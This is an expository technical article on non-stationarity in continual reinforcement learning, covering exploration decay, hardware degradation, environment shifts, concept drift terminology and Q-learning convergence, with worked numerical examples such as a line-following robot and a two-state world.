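# Non-stationarity in continual reinforcement learning from exploration decay, hardware degradation and environment shifts

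## What can change when an agent learns from its own experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. The agent isn't given correct answers. It gathers its own data, and its actions affect what it gathers, whereas a supervised model usually learns from labelled examples that somebody else collected. Non-stationarity means change over time in the process an agent learns from. The agent itself can cause the change, since it usually explores less as training goes on. The change can also come from the agent's hardware, when a sensor drifts or a motor wears, or from the outside world. Continual reinforcement learning studies agents that have to keep learning through such changes.

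These changes differ in whether they make the agent's past data outdated. When an agent explores less, its environment stays the same, so its earlier records of that environment remain accurate. After a motor wears, the agent's commands no longer produce many of the results stored in its memory.

### The learning loop, in a robot that follows a line

Bagus and Gepperth (2022), in *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning*, simulated a robot simple enough to show all the parts. It is about 9.5 centimetres long, with a motor for each of its two wheels and a camera that points at the floor, and its task is to follow a dark line. Five times a second it receives an image and picks one of nine pairs of wheel speeds, which drive it straight, left or right at various speeds or leave it standing. The reward depends on d, the position of the line's left edge in an image W pixels wide:

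r = 0.5 − |d − W/2| / (W/2)

The robot receives a reward of +0.5 when the edge lies in the middle of the image, −0.5 when it lies at the margin, and −1 when the robot loses the line or stands still.

The usual mathematical model of such a loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward function, and transition dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probability of each next state s' given the current state and the action the agent commands. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

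Q-learning, the method Bagus and Gepperth used, works through estimates Q(s,a) of how much discounted reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves one estimate a little way towards a target:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s',a') ]

The bracket is the target, the maximum is over all actions a' in the next state, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the image is 100 pixels wide and a left turn moves the line's edge from pixel 30 to pixel 45, with a reward of 0.4. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, an old estimate of 1.0 and a best estimate of 2.0 at the new position, the target is 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2, and the estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.12.

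A robot that always took the action with the highest estimated value might never discover that another action is better if that action's first results were unlucky. The common remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. With nine actions and ε = 0.9, it takes the top-rated action 20% of the time and each of the others 10%. At ε = 0.09, the figures are 92% and 1%. Designers usually lower ε on a schedule, which is called exploration decay. Training therefore involves a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and a behaviour policy, which includes the random moves and determines what the robot does.

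Q-learning is off-policy, which means that it learns about the greedy policy while following the behaviour policy. Its target uses the value of the best next action, regardless of which action the robot takes next. A random swerve is therefore as useful for learning as a deliberate turn, because in both cases the next state is sampled from P(s'|s,a).

That property makes it possible to learn from old data. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table of estimates with a neural network and trained it on video games. Their agent stored its most recent million transitions in a replay buffer and trained on random draws from it. They did this partly because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training batches, and partly because the data depend on which actions the agent currently rates highest. When the highest-rated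 move changes from left to right, for example, most new samples start coming from the right-hand side instead of the left. This feedback loop can trap the network in a poor solution or make it diverge. Random draws from the buffer reduce these swings by averaging over many past behaviours.

Bagus and Gepperth point out that replay slows an agent's reaction when the world changes, because new samples need time to make up a significant share of the buffer. If a full buffer holds a million transitions and is sampled uniformly, nine in ten samples still predate the change 100,000 steps later.

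The robot also never receives the state itself. A single image of the floor does not show how fast the robot is moving or whether a curve lies just ahead. This is called partial observability, and the model for it adds an observation mechanism p(o|s), the probability of each sensor reading o given the true state s. Agents make up for some of the missing information with memory. Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames, and the line follower's neural controllers used the last five images.

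### Where each change enters

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · P(s'|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s')

The chain rule of probability alone gives a longer product, in which the next state and the reward may also depend on the observation. Two assumptions shorten it. By the Markov property, the image has no influence on where the robot goes once the state and the action are given. Likewise the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, but not on the image. (The line follower strains this last assumption, since its reward comes from image processing. A crooked camera would distort its rewards along with its observations.)

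The factor p(s) is the robot's visitation distribution, which is how often it is at each position over a given period. This distribution cannot be set directly. A separate mechanism picks the state only at a reset, when somebody puts the robot back on the track. Every later state results from the step before, so the other factors together produce the visitation distribution over many steps.

Exploration is part of p(a|s,o). When ε falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the probabilities of the nine actions change but the other mechanisms don't. A competent robot then spends far more time with the line near the middle of the image. This is a sampling shift, which is a change in the visitation distribution while dynamics, rewards, sensors and actuators stay the same.

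Sensor degradation changes p(o|s). If the camera slips so that everything appears ten pixels too far to the right, the floor and wheels behave as before, but a reading of 50, which used to mean the robot was centred, now means it is ten pixels off.

For actuators the placement depends on what the letter a stands for. Suppose the robot commands both wheels to turn at 0.10 metres per second and a worn left motor delivers 0.08. With wheels nine centimetres apart, "straight ahead" has become a left turn of about 13 degrees per second. If a meant the wheel speeds actually achieved, the fault would lie in p(a|s,o), since the same policy now produces different actions, and the dynamics would be untouched. If a is the command, the fault lies in P(s'|s,a). To see why, let m be the motion that the hardware produces, and split the dynamics into a hardware part h and a physical part w:

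P(s'|s,a) = Σ h(m|a) · w(s'|s,m), summed over all motions m

Wear changes h, so P changes even if the physics in w stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues apply this reasoning to random noise on actions. Because a denotes the action before the noise, the noise counts as a change in the transition dynamics. This convention suits a learning agent, which knows and stores its commands but often can't measure how its motors carried them out. However, a weak motor and a slippery floor then both change P(s'|s,a), and an agent that estimates only this distribution has no obvious way to tell them apart. Faults in the computer that runs the policy, such as lower numerical precision, can change the command itself, and Wibowo and colleagues assign such changes to p(a|s,o).

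Changes in the outside world can affect the transitions, the rewards or the initial state. A wet floor changes P(s'|s,a), and an operator who decides to reward keeping the line on the left changes p(r|s,a,s'). Wibowo and colleagues treat any layout that stays fixed between resets as part of the initial state, so adding a curve to the track changes p(s) at reset.

| Source | Factor that changes | Example in the robot | Transitions already stored |
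|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration decay | p(a\|s,o) | ε falls from 0.9 to 0.09 | Still true |
| Sensor degradation | p(o\|s) | The camera slips by ten pixels | True of the old readings, misleading for the new ones |
| Actuator degradation | P(s'\|s,a) | The left motor delivers 0.08 for 0.10 | False for commands that use the left motor |
| Environment shift: dynamics | P(s'\|s,a) | The floor gets wet | False wherever the floor is wet |
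| Environment shift: reward | p(r\|s,a,s') | The operator moves the target position | Next states true, rewards false |
| Environment shift: new situations | p(s) at reset | The track gains a curve | Still true, with nothing in them about curves |

### Virtual and real drift

The last column of the table corresponds to an older idea in classification called "concept drift", a change in the process that generates the data. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift in a stream of inputs X with labels y. Real drift changes P(y|X), the probability of a label given the input, for inputs that occurred before, so the same input may need a different label. Virtual drift changes P(X), the distribution of inputs, and leaves the labels of earlier inputs unchanged.

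Virtual drift originally meant any change in P(X) that calls for a model update, and later writers used the term for changes in P(y) or P(X|y) that leave P(y|X) alone. Cossu and colleagues narrow it to exposure to parts of the input space that are new or were rare, because they want to know whether the new data contradict the old data or only extend them. They distinguish two forms. In a "zoom-in" drift, the inputs concentrate on a region that earlier data covered only thinly, and a model that fits that region only roughly may need retraining even though P(y|X) has not changed. In an "expansionary" drift, inputs arrive from a region absent from the earlier data.

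Both forms can occur in the robot. A zoom-in happens as ε falls, because nearly all the images then show a line close to the centre, and the controller has to make finer distinctions there than it did while swerving. An expansion happens when the track gains its first curve. An environment shift is therefore not always a real drift, because the world can change by adding something without contradicting anything the agent has learned.

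Applying these terms to reinforcement learning requires deciding what counts as the label. Cossu and colleagues use the best action. In their example, a robot earns a reward for touching a certain object. Introducing a different object with its own rule is virtual drift, while punishing the robot for touching the original object is real drift. They consider the learner's own changing behaviour to be mainly virtual drift, because it changes the observations but not the best action in a given situation.

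Lowering ε does not change the correct action values in Q-learning, because the optimal value of an action depends only on the dynamics, the rewards and γ. It can change them in on-policy methods, which estimate the value of the behaviour policy itself. For example, a robot that swerves less as ε falls can collect more reward from the same position, so the correct value of that position changes. Even in Q-learning, the target r + γ max Q(s',a') contains the agent's own estimates, so the target for the same transition changes as those estimates improve. This resembles real drift when training the network, although the correct values stay the same. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) distinguishes this difficulty from that of a training distribution that depends on the policy.

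Checking only whether the best action has changed can also miss small changes. If both motors lose two per cent of their speed, every stored transition becomes slightly inaccurate, but the best command at each position is very probably the same as before. A finer test is whether the probabilities of the next state and the reward have changed for each state and command. By that test, the weaker motors are a small real drift, while falling exploration in a fully observed world is only a virtual drift. Below, "virtual" and "real" refer to this finer test, because a replay buffer stores transitions rather than best actions.

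### What counts as non-stationarity

Researchers mostly agree on these facts but disagree about which of them to call non-stationarity, partly because mathematics has two relevant notions. A random process is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of its values at any set of times stays the same when all the times shift by an equal amount. A transition rule is time-homogeneous if P(s'|s,a) does not depend on time. A robot with a falling ε on a fixed track has time-homogeneous dynamics but produces data that are far from stationary, so whether this case counts as non-stationary depends on whether the term describes the data or the dynamics.

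Bagus and Gepperth focus on the agent's data, which they say undergo concept drift even in a fixed environment. This is partly because random outcomes seem to contradict each other early on, and partly because the agent samples states and actions differently as exploration decreases, which they call "another source of concept drift". They reserve "environment shift" for changes in the world, such as the switch from a straight track to one with curves in their experiment. They focus on the data because deep networks suffer from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while learning from new data, which happens when the data change, regardless of the cause.

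Mnih and colleagues listed the changing data distribution as one obstacle to combining deep learning with reinforcement learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) calls the data stream "partly endogenous", meaning that the current policy determines which states and outcomes the agent meets. A failure to explore therefore also limits the evidence the agent will have for adapting later.

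Wibowo and colleagues count a change as a shift only if at least one generating function differs before and after. If the data change only because learning has updated the policy's parameters, no shift has occurred. In their example, obstacles move one cell at every step. The scene keeps changing, but the rule that moves the obstacles is constant, so there is no shift until somebody replaces it, say with random moves. They want to keep claims honest, because authors call a method "robust to non-stationarity" after testing it against one or two disturbances, and readers can't tell from the label which ones. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected and mapped had tested a change in the observation mechanism. Another argument for the strict rule is that every agent that learns changes its own data. If that counted as a shift, no learning agent would have a stable "before" to compare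 with an "after".

Exploration decay is hard to classify under this rule. ε is not a learned parameter, so lowering it changes p(a|s,o) for given parameters, which the definition, read literally, seems to count as a change in how the agent implements its policy. But a schedule that the designer fixed in advance resembles the rule that moves the obstacles. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the taxonomy, but the case shows that "mechanism" is not self-explanatory either.

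*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier survey by Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), classifies problems by two properties, scope and driver. The scope lists which elements vary with time, which can be the states, the actions, the rewards, the transition function, the observation function or the set of observations. The driver describes what the variation depends on. A passive change happens regardless of what the agent does, an active change depends on the agent's actions, and a hybrid change combines the two. The survey also includes a stationary driver, for cases such as tasks that arrive at random from a fixed pool. The scope does not include the policy, so it is empty when only exploration falls, which is consistent with the stricter usage. The driver adds a distinction that the five factors lack. A motor that rusts in storage and a motor that wears out through hard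 driving both change P(s'|s,a), but only in the second case could the robot slow the damage by driving differently.

Khetarpal and colleagues also show that whether a problem is non-stationary depends on how it is described. Any process whose dynamics or rewards change with time can be made stationary by adding the time to the state and hiding it from the agent. The agent then faces partial observability instead of non-stationarity. The wear on the robot's motor can also be treated as a hidden part of the state. Khetarpal and colleagues regard the two views as complementary. Changing functions describe the problem as the agent meets it, while a hidden state makes long-run behaviour easier to analyse because the larger system is stationary.

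Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, come at the question from systems already in use. They list four sources of non-stationarity after deployment:

- change that the agent's own actions cause, as when a recommendation system alters the tastes of its users
- change in the environment's dynamics from outside causes, among which they count ageing hardware
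- goals that evolve because people revise what they want
- novelty, meaning situations that no finite training phase could have included

They argue that any of these changes can make a frozen policy inadequate, and that an agent that still receives a reward signal should use it to adapt.

A change that an agent causes in the world is easily confused with a sampling shift, because both begin with the agent's behaviour. In a sampling shift, the robot visits different places, but each place responds as it always did. If the robot's tyres gradually scuff the line off the floor, the place itself has changed, and the robot's old images of that stretch no longer match what it will find. Behdin and her co-authors use a broader category of agent-caused change. Their main case is the ride-sharing company Lyft, where every match between a driver and a rider moves the driver and so alters which matches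 are available next. If the state includes the drivers' positions, this is an ordinary transition under constant rules. It is non-stationary only for an agent whose state representation omits those positions.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) covers agents that adapt through the history in their input while their parameters stay fixed. It defines non-stationarity as change over time that alters which accumulated evidence remains valid for action. This is close to the difference between virtual and real drift, but the paper's list of sources includes the behaviour policy that produced the data, along with rewards, transitions, observations and the action interface. The behaviour policy matters because the validity of data depends on how the agent uses them. For example, a clumsy driver's log still shows how a robot moves in response to its controls,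 so an agent that estimates dynamics or optimal values can keep using it. An agent that imitates the log has reason to distrust it, because it demonstrates poor driving.

None of the disputed usages is simply wrong, and the choice between them matters little as long as the mechanism is named. From here on, we use "non-stationarity" in Bagus and Gepperth's broad sense, to mean any lasting change in the data an agent learns from, including change caused by falling exploration. We use the five factors to identify the source of the change. We call it "sampling shift" when the mechanisms of the world and the hardware stay constant, and we use "environment shift" only for changes in the world outside the agent's hardware.

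### When a problem is continual

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition that is now most widely used. It calls a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning, so changing data alone do not make a problem continual. The formal version starts from a "basis", a set of fixed behaviours that an agent can search through, such as every possible setting of a given network's weights. An agent reaches the basis if, from some point on, it always acts like one member of that set. The problem is continual relative to the basis if no optimal agent ever reaches it. Meinert and colleagues add conditions to this definition for the setting they target, including that the agent gets no signal when a task changes and no reset that undoes its mistakes.

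Abel et al. illustrate the idea with a grid world that switches at random among ten versions with different walls and rewards. The chance of a switch is 0.001 per step, so a version lasts a thousand steps on average, and the agent cannot observe which one is active. They ran two Q-learners, both with ε fixed at 0.15. One kept its step size α at 0.1 and the other shrank it to zero. Over 250 runs, the learner with the constant step size earned the higher average reward, as expected, because a policy that suits one version is wrong after the next switch. Both agents kept exploring at the same rate, but the one with the shrinking step size stopped learning from new experience.

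If the line follower runs on a single dry track with sound hardware, and the basis includes the best fixed policy for that track, then that policy is itself an optimal agent that never switches to another. The definition therefore excludes this problem, however much the robot's data changed while ε was falling. Learning under a sampling shift may be difficult, but the robot could at some point stop learning without performing any worse.

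Whether a problem is continual does depend on the basis. If a controller is so small that it can hold only one steering rule, and the track combines long straights with tight bends, the best such controller keeps readjusting on every lap even though nothing in the world changes. The problem is therefore continual relative to that basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, every continual problem has another basis relative to which it is not continual. They think the definition is still meaningful because memory and computing power limit what a designer can choose in practice. Behdin and colleagues make the same point by contrasting a checkers program that has provably solved the game, and so gains nothing from further learning, with most deployed agents, which face a world too large for any policy they could store.

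They also distinguish a learner's difficulties from the problem it faces. Forgetting and plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn from new data after long or shifting training, are difficulties of neural networks, and neither makes a problem continual. For example, suppose a low ε has kept a robot near the centre of the image for a week, and its network has forgotten how to recover from the margin. The robot has a real difficulty with its data, but a fixed policy would still solve its task.

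## How falling exploration changes the data in a fixed environment

Bagus and Gepperth claim that an agent's data drift even in a fixed environment. A stronger version of this claim is that sampling changes even when the environment and the policy are both static. Whether the stronger version is true depends on whether "policy" means the greedy policy or the behaviour policy. It also depends on whether a change in sampling means a change in the probabilities that generate the data or only a difference between one batch and the next.

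### A fixed greedy policy and a falling ε

Take a world with two states, L and R, and two actions, "go to L" and "go to R", which always work. The greedy action is "go to R" in both states, and a random action picks either with equal chance. The agent therefore chooses "go to L" with probability ε/2 wherever it stands. Since each action decides the next state, the agent spends a share ε/2 of its time in L. To produce the pair (L, "go to L") it has to choose "go to L" twice running, so that pair makes up ε/2 × ε/2 = ε²/4 of the data. These are the expected counts in 10,000 steps:

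| ε | R, "go to R" | R, "go to L" | L, "go to R" | L, "go to L" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 9,025 | 475 | 475 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 50 | 50 | 0.25 |

A tenfold cut in ε makes the rarest state-action pair a hundred times rarer. The effect is far larger for situations that take more exploratory moves to reach. Suppose an agent reaches a cell only after ten exploratory moves in a row, each with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, the chance that it has just made all ten is about one in ten trillion. The transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) don't depend on ε, so "go to L" from L leads to L at every ε.

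Here the visitation distribution changes while the environment and the greedy policy stay fixed. The behaviour policy, which generates the data, changes with every cut in ε. The claim that the distribution shifts under a fixed policy is therefore true only if "policy" means the greedy policy.

Falling ε also changes the agent's score. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for staying in R and 0 otherwise. Its average reward per step is then (1 − ε/2)², which rises from 0.25 at ε = 1 to 0.90 at ε = 0.1 even if the agent learns nothing. This is a good reason to follow Bista in separating training from evaluation, during which the agent usually acts greedily or with a small ε.

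Exploration schedules differ considerably. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, ε by default falls linearly from 0.8 to 0.05 over the first quarter of the training episodes. In *Reward-Incremental Reinforcement Learning*, Denker and Gepperth (2025) trained a simulated robot on coloured cubes, one cube per task, and lowered ε from 1.0 by 0.00015 per step towards a floor of 0.2. Each task lasts 5,000 steps, so the first ends at ε = 0.25. They reset ε to 0.8 at the start of each new task, and it reaches the floor 4,000 steps later. Cossu and colleagues also classify drifts by speed. In their terms, the steady decline is an incremental drift and the jump back to 0.8 is an abrupt one.

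The exploration schedule seems to matter more when there is more to explore. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) compared four schedules that lowered ε from 1.0 to 0.05 over 90, 95, 98 or 99% of training. In the smaller of two versions of the problem, the differences between schedules were no larger than those between random seeds. In the larger version, mean final rewards ranged from 278 to 304, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002), and the slowest schedule did best even though it left the agent the least time at low ε. But all four schedules were slow, so the comparison can't show what happens when ε falls early, as it does in *NFQ2.0*.

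### A fixed behaviour policy that has not settled

Now hold ε at 0.1, so that the behaviour policy is constant too. In the world above the data settle after one step, because the next state doesn't depend on the current one. Suppose instead that a door between L and R jams nine times in ten, and that the agent then stays where it is, whatever it commanded. In the long run it still spends 5% of its time in L. If it starts there, though, the probability of finding it in L after t steps is

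0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9^t

which is 38% after ten steps and 5.5% after fifty. On average, the first hundred steps include 14.5 visits to L and the second hundred include 5.

The strong claim is literally true here, but only for a while, as the probabilities change while the environment and the whole behaviour policy stay the same. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measures how long this lasts by the mixing time, the number of steps after which the distribution of state-action pairs, from the worst starting point, is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of its long-run form. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For the jamming door, the mixing time is 14 steps.

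Some processes never settle in this sense. For example, an agent that alternates strictly between two states is always in the same one on even steps. Chen and colleagues note that Q-learning doesn't strictly need the distribution to settle. It's enough if the agent has a good chance of visiting every state-action pair within some finite length of time. Each reset starts the transient again. If resets come at a steady rate, they add a repeating pattern to the data but no lasting trend.

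### Settled probabilities and correlated samples

After the agent with the jamming door has run long enough, its probability of being in L settles at 5% at every step. The distribution has stopped changing, but stretches of data still differ. A stay in R lasts 200 steps on average and a stay in L about ten, so visits to L come in clumps. About 58% of hundred-step stretches contain no visit to L, compared with 0.6% if the steps were independent.

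The process is strictly stationary and the agent's behaviour has not changed, though somebody comparing two such stretches could easily conclude that it had. The claim therefore reduces to the fact that finite samples vary, and that correlated ones vary more. The conflicting random outcomes that Bagus and Gepperth count as concept drift are also sampling variation, since the probabilities of those outcomes do not change.

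This can still harm a network that trains on consecutive steps, much as a true shift would, because each update is based on the latest samples. Sampling randomly from a replay buffer helps most when the buffer covers many stays in each state. A buffer of a hundred steps would be little help to the agent with the jamming door.

### Values and targets that move

In real training the greedy policy also changes. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes three main ways in which learning is non-stationary even if the environment is not. One is that the visited states shift as the policy improves. A random policy stays near its starting point, while a better one reaches states further away. Improvement can therefore widen the range of states in the data while falling ε narrows it.

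The other two movements are in what the agent tries to estimate. In on-policy methods, the correct values change with the policy. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with three states and two actions, l and r. With γ = 0.9 and no exploration, r is the better action in one of the states, worth 75.8 against 74.9 for l. But r leads towards a state where one wrong move greatly reduces the return. If the agent explores half the time, it sometimes makes that move, and l becomes the better action, worth 58.8 against 58.6 for r. The transitions and rewards are the same in both calculations. An agent that learns the value of its own behaviour, as SARSA does, should therefore reverse its preference as exploration falls. SARSA's target uses the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning's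 uses the action with the highest estimate.

Bootstrapped targets change even under a fixed policy because they contain the agent's own estimates. In the two-state world, suppose again that staying in R gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the true value of staying is 10. If all estimates start at zero, the first target for this transition is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the target for the same transition is 6.7 after a hundred updates, and it keeps rising towards 10.

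Deep Q-learning computes the targets with a second network, a copy of the first that it refreshes only at intervals. The targets then move in jumps instead of smoothly, but they are easier to follow because they stay fixed between refreshes. According to *Unraveling the Rainbow* (2025), a study of value-based methods for scheduling problems, this helps to reduce divergence. Bista explains that the algorithm treats the target as a fixed label within a single gradient step. Accidentally letting gradients flow through the target changes the algorithm and may make its updates unstable.

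### Why a table of values still converges

For all this movement, Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values Q* with probability 1. Singh and colleagues give conditions that come to the following:

- There are finitely many states and actions, the dynamics and rewards are constant, and each state-action pair has its own entry in the table.
- The rewards have finite variance.
- Every pair occurs infinitely often.
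- For each pair, the step sizes α add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. One over the number of visits to the pair is an example.

The infinite sum allows an estimate to travel as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. Nothing in the list fixes how often each pair occurs relative to the others. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, show why the proportions don't affect the end point. Let μ(s,a) be the long-run share of a pair in the data. The average change in its estimate per step is then

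α · μ(s,a) · [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

where the sum is over next states s', the maximum is over a', and r(s,a) is the average reward. The sampling appears only as the factor μ in front. Learning comes to rest when the bracket is zero for every pair, and as long as no μ is zero, only Q* satisfies that. A sampling shift changes how fast each entry moves, but not where it ends up.

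The speed of convergence can change a lot as ε falls. Without the factor α, this average update multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − μ_min(1 − γ), where μ_min is the rarest state-action pair's share of the data. In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, this guarantees that the largest error shrinks by at least 2.5% per step at ε = 1, but only 0.025% at ε = 0.1.

An agent that acts at random forever can satisfy every condition for its estimates to converge and still behave badly. Singh and colleagues define learning policies that are "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. A GLIE policy takes every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and in the limit it acts greedily with probability 1. With such a policy, both the estimates and the behaviour of Q-learning become optimal. SARSA needs the greedy limit even for its estimates to reach Q*, because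 it learns the value of the policy it follows, including any exploration.

ε can fall to zero without satisfying GLIE. Suppose ε = 1/t at step t, the agent starts in R, and "go to R" is always the greedy action. The chance of seeing the pair (L, "go to L") at step t ≥ 2 is 1/(4t(t − 1)). Over an infinite run these chances add up to a quarter, so at least three runs in four never contain the pair, although the agent visits L infinitely often.

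Singh and colleagues avoid this by setting ε separately for each state, to c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and c is between 0 and 1. A rarely visited state then keeps a high ε, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, the agent never stops trying any action, as long as it can get from every state to every other. Random actions still become very rare. With c = 0.9, a million visits to R include about 13 of them, of which six or seven lead to L. The pair (L, "go to L") occurs roughly once in that time.

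Exploration schedules with a floor, such as 0.05 in *NFQ2.0*, never become greedy in the limit. Q-learning's estimates can still converge under them, and the agent can adapt more easily if the environment changes. A purely greedy learner has no guarantee of either kind, though Singh and colleagues point out that some did very well, including the best backgammon program of the time.

### Finite time and neural networks

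No agent has an infinite run. For a fixed behaviour policy, Chen and colleagues give the number of steps that Q-learning needs to bring every estimate within ξ of its true value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

1 / (μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ ξ²) + t_mix / (μ_min (1 − γ))

where t_mix is the mixing time. The second term is the price of an unsettled start. It hardly depends on the accuracy wanted, and *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) describes it as a cost that arises at the very beginning and is then spread over the run. The first term is the lasting one, and a matching lower bound shows that for this algorithm it can't be improved in general. In the two-state world 1/μ_min is 4/ε², which means 4 at ε = 1, 400 at ε = 0.1 and 40,000 at ε = 0.01.

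*The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (Szepesvári, 1997) supports the same conclusion. With step sizes of one over the number of visits, its bound on the error shrinks as 1/t^(R(1 − γ)) when that exponent is below one half, where R is the rarest state-action pair's share of visits divided by the most common pair's share. With γ = 0.9, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many steps even under uniform sampling. At ε = 0.1, where R is about 0.003, the bound barely shrinks in any realistic run. This is only an upper bound, and Chen and colleagues, who tune the step size to the length of the run, get a much less pessimistic result. Szepesvári also noted that the theorem does not apply if behaviour becomes optimal in the limit, because the long-run distribution then excludes the inferior actions.

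These bounds may overstate the practical loss because they require accurate estimates for every state-action pair. If "go to R" is the best action, a poor estimate for (L, "go to L") does not reduce the agent's reward. The loss is serious when the rarely tried action is the best one.

Nanda and Chen analyse a behaviour policy that changes with the estimates. It mixes random actions with a softmax rule, which gives higher-rated actions higher probabilities and changes smoothly as the estimates change. The convergence speed in their bound contains the factor (ε/|A|)^r, where |A| is the number of actions and r grows with the number of steps it takes to get around the environment. This is the same compounding as in the two-state table. Their bound on how far the behaviour falls short of optimal has a term that grows with ε². More exploration therefore makes the estimates converge faster but the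 behaviour worse. Their proof does not cover exact ε-greedy choice, because a tiny change in two nearly equal estimates can flip the greedy action and with it the visitation distribution. They know of no finite-time analysis that covers it.

A table's entry for L does not change while the agent is in R, but every update to a neural network changes all its trainable weights, as Bagus and Gepperth note. The proportions of L and R in the data can therefore affect which values the network learns, as well as how quickly it learns them. In the two-state world with a reward for staying in R, the true values are 9 for L and 10 for R. Suppose a network is so small that it has to give both states the same value. The least-squares fit to the true values is then 9.5 at ε = 1 and 9.95 at ε = 0.1, although neither true value has changed. A larger network could represent both values, but it may still lose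 accuracy in L once L has almost vanished from its training data.

Convergence guarantees are weaker with function approximation. For the simplest kind, a weighted sum of fixed features, *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves only that the estimates end up within a bounded region, which is large on some problems. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that in large or continuous state spaces the agent may never see the same state twice, so the condition of infinite visits fails too.

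Vanishing step sizes are also questionable when the targets move for most of training. *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* argues that an agent should follow the moving solution rather than try to converge to it, even in a stationary environment, and proposes a method based on the Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar view for agents with limited memory and computing power, and add that forgetting is harmful only if the forgotten information becomes useful again. For instance, an agent that has lost its estimates for L is worse off only if it goes back there.

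The tabular guarantee also assumes that the agent can tell L from R. If both produce the same sensor reading, a change in how often each occurs also changes the distribution of outcomes the agent observes after that reading.

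## When changed sampling looks like changed dynamics

In a variant of the earlier two-state world, L and R produce the same sensor reading. The agent still spends a share 1 − ε/2 of its time in R. A bell rings occasionally, at the same rate in both states, and the agent responds with an action a, which reaches a goal with probability 0.9 from R and 0.1 from L. The agent then continues from the state it was in.

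At ε = 1, half of the bells ring while the agent is in R, so a succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. At ε = 0.2, 90% of the bells ring while the agent is in R, and the success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The world and the hardware have not changed, but a appears much more reliable to the agent, which has only its readings and commands to go by.

### Averaging over hidden states

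The agent's records give it an estimate of P(o'|o,a), the probability of the next reading o' after reading o and command a. These are the apparent dynamics. To see what they consist of, split the cases by the true state s:

P(o'|o,a) = Σ P(s|o,a) · P(o'|s,a), summed over all states s

By the Markov property, the second factor can leave out o. It depends only on the true dynamics and the sensors: P(o'|s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) p(o'|s'), summed over next states s'. Bayes' rule gives the first factor:

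P(s|o,a) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) / [the same product summed over all states]

The apparent dynamics therefore depend on four of the five factors from the learning loop, all except the reward function. A sampling shift affects them through one of these factors, the visitation distribution p(s).

If the agent chooses its action from the current reading alone, p(a|s,o) is the same for every state that produces o and cancels. The weights are then P(s|o), the share of each state among the visits that produce the reading. This fails if whoever chooses the actions knows more than the reading. For example, a human operator who can see the room might take action a only in R. The logged success rate would then be 0.9 even if half the bells rang in L.

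The formula also assumes that the dynamics, the sensors and the behaviour policy stay constant long enough for the visitation distribution to settle, and that the agent keeps trying a after reading o. When only two states produce a reading, the shift in the apparent probability is the change in the first state's share times the difference between the two true probabilities, which here is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. There is no shift if both states respond to a in the same way, or if falling exploration makes the reading rarer without changing the mix of states that produce it. There is also no shift if each reading comes from only one state, because that state has a weight of 1 however often the agent visits it. A sensor fault can make a shift possible in this last case by giving the same reading for states that the agent could previously tell apart.

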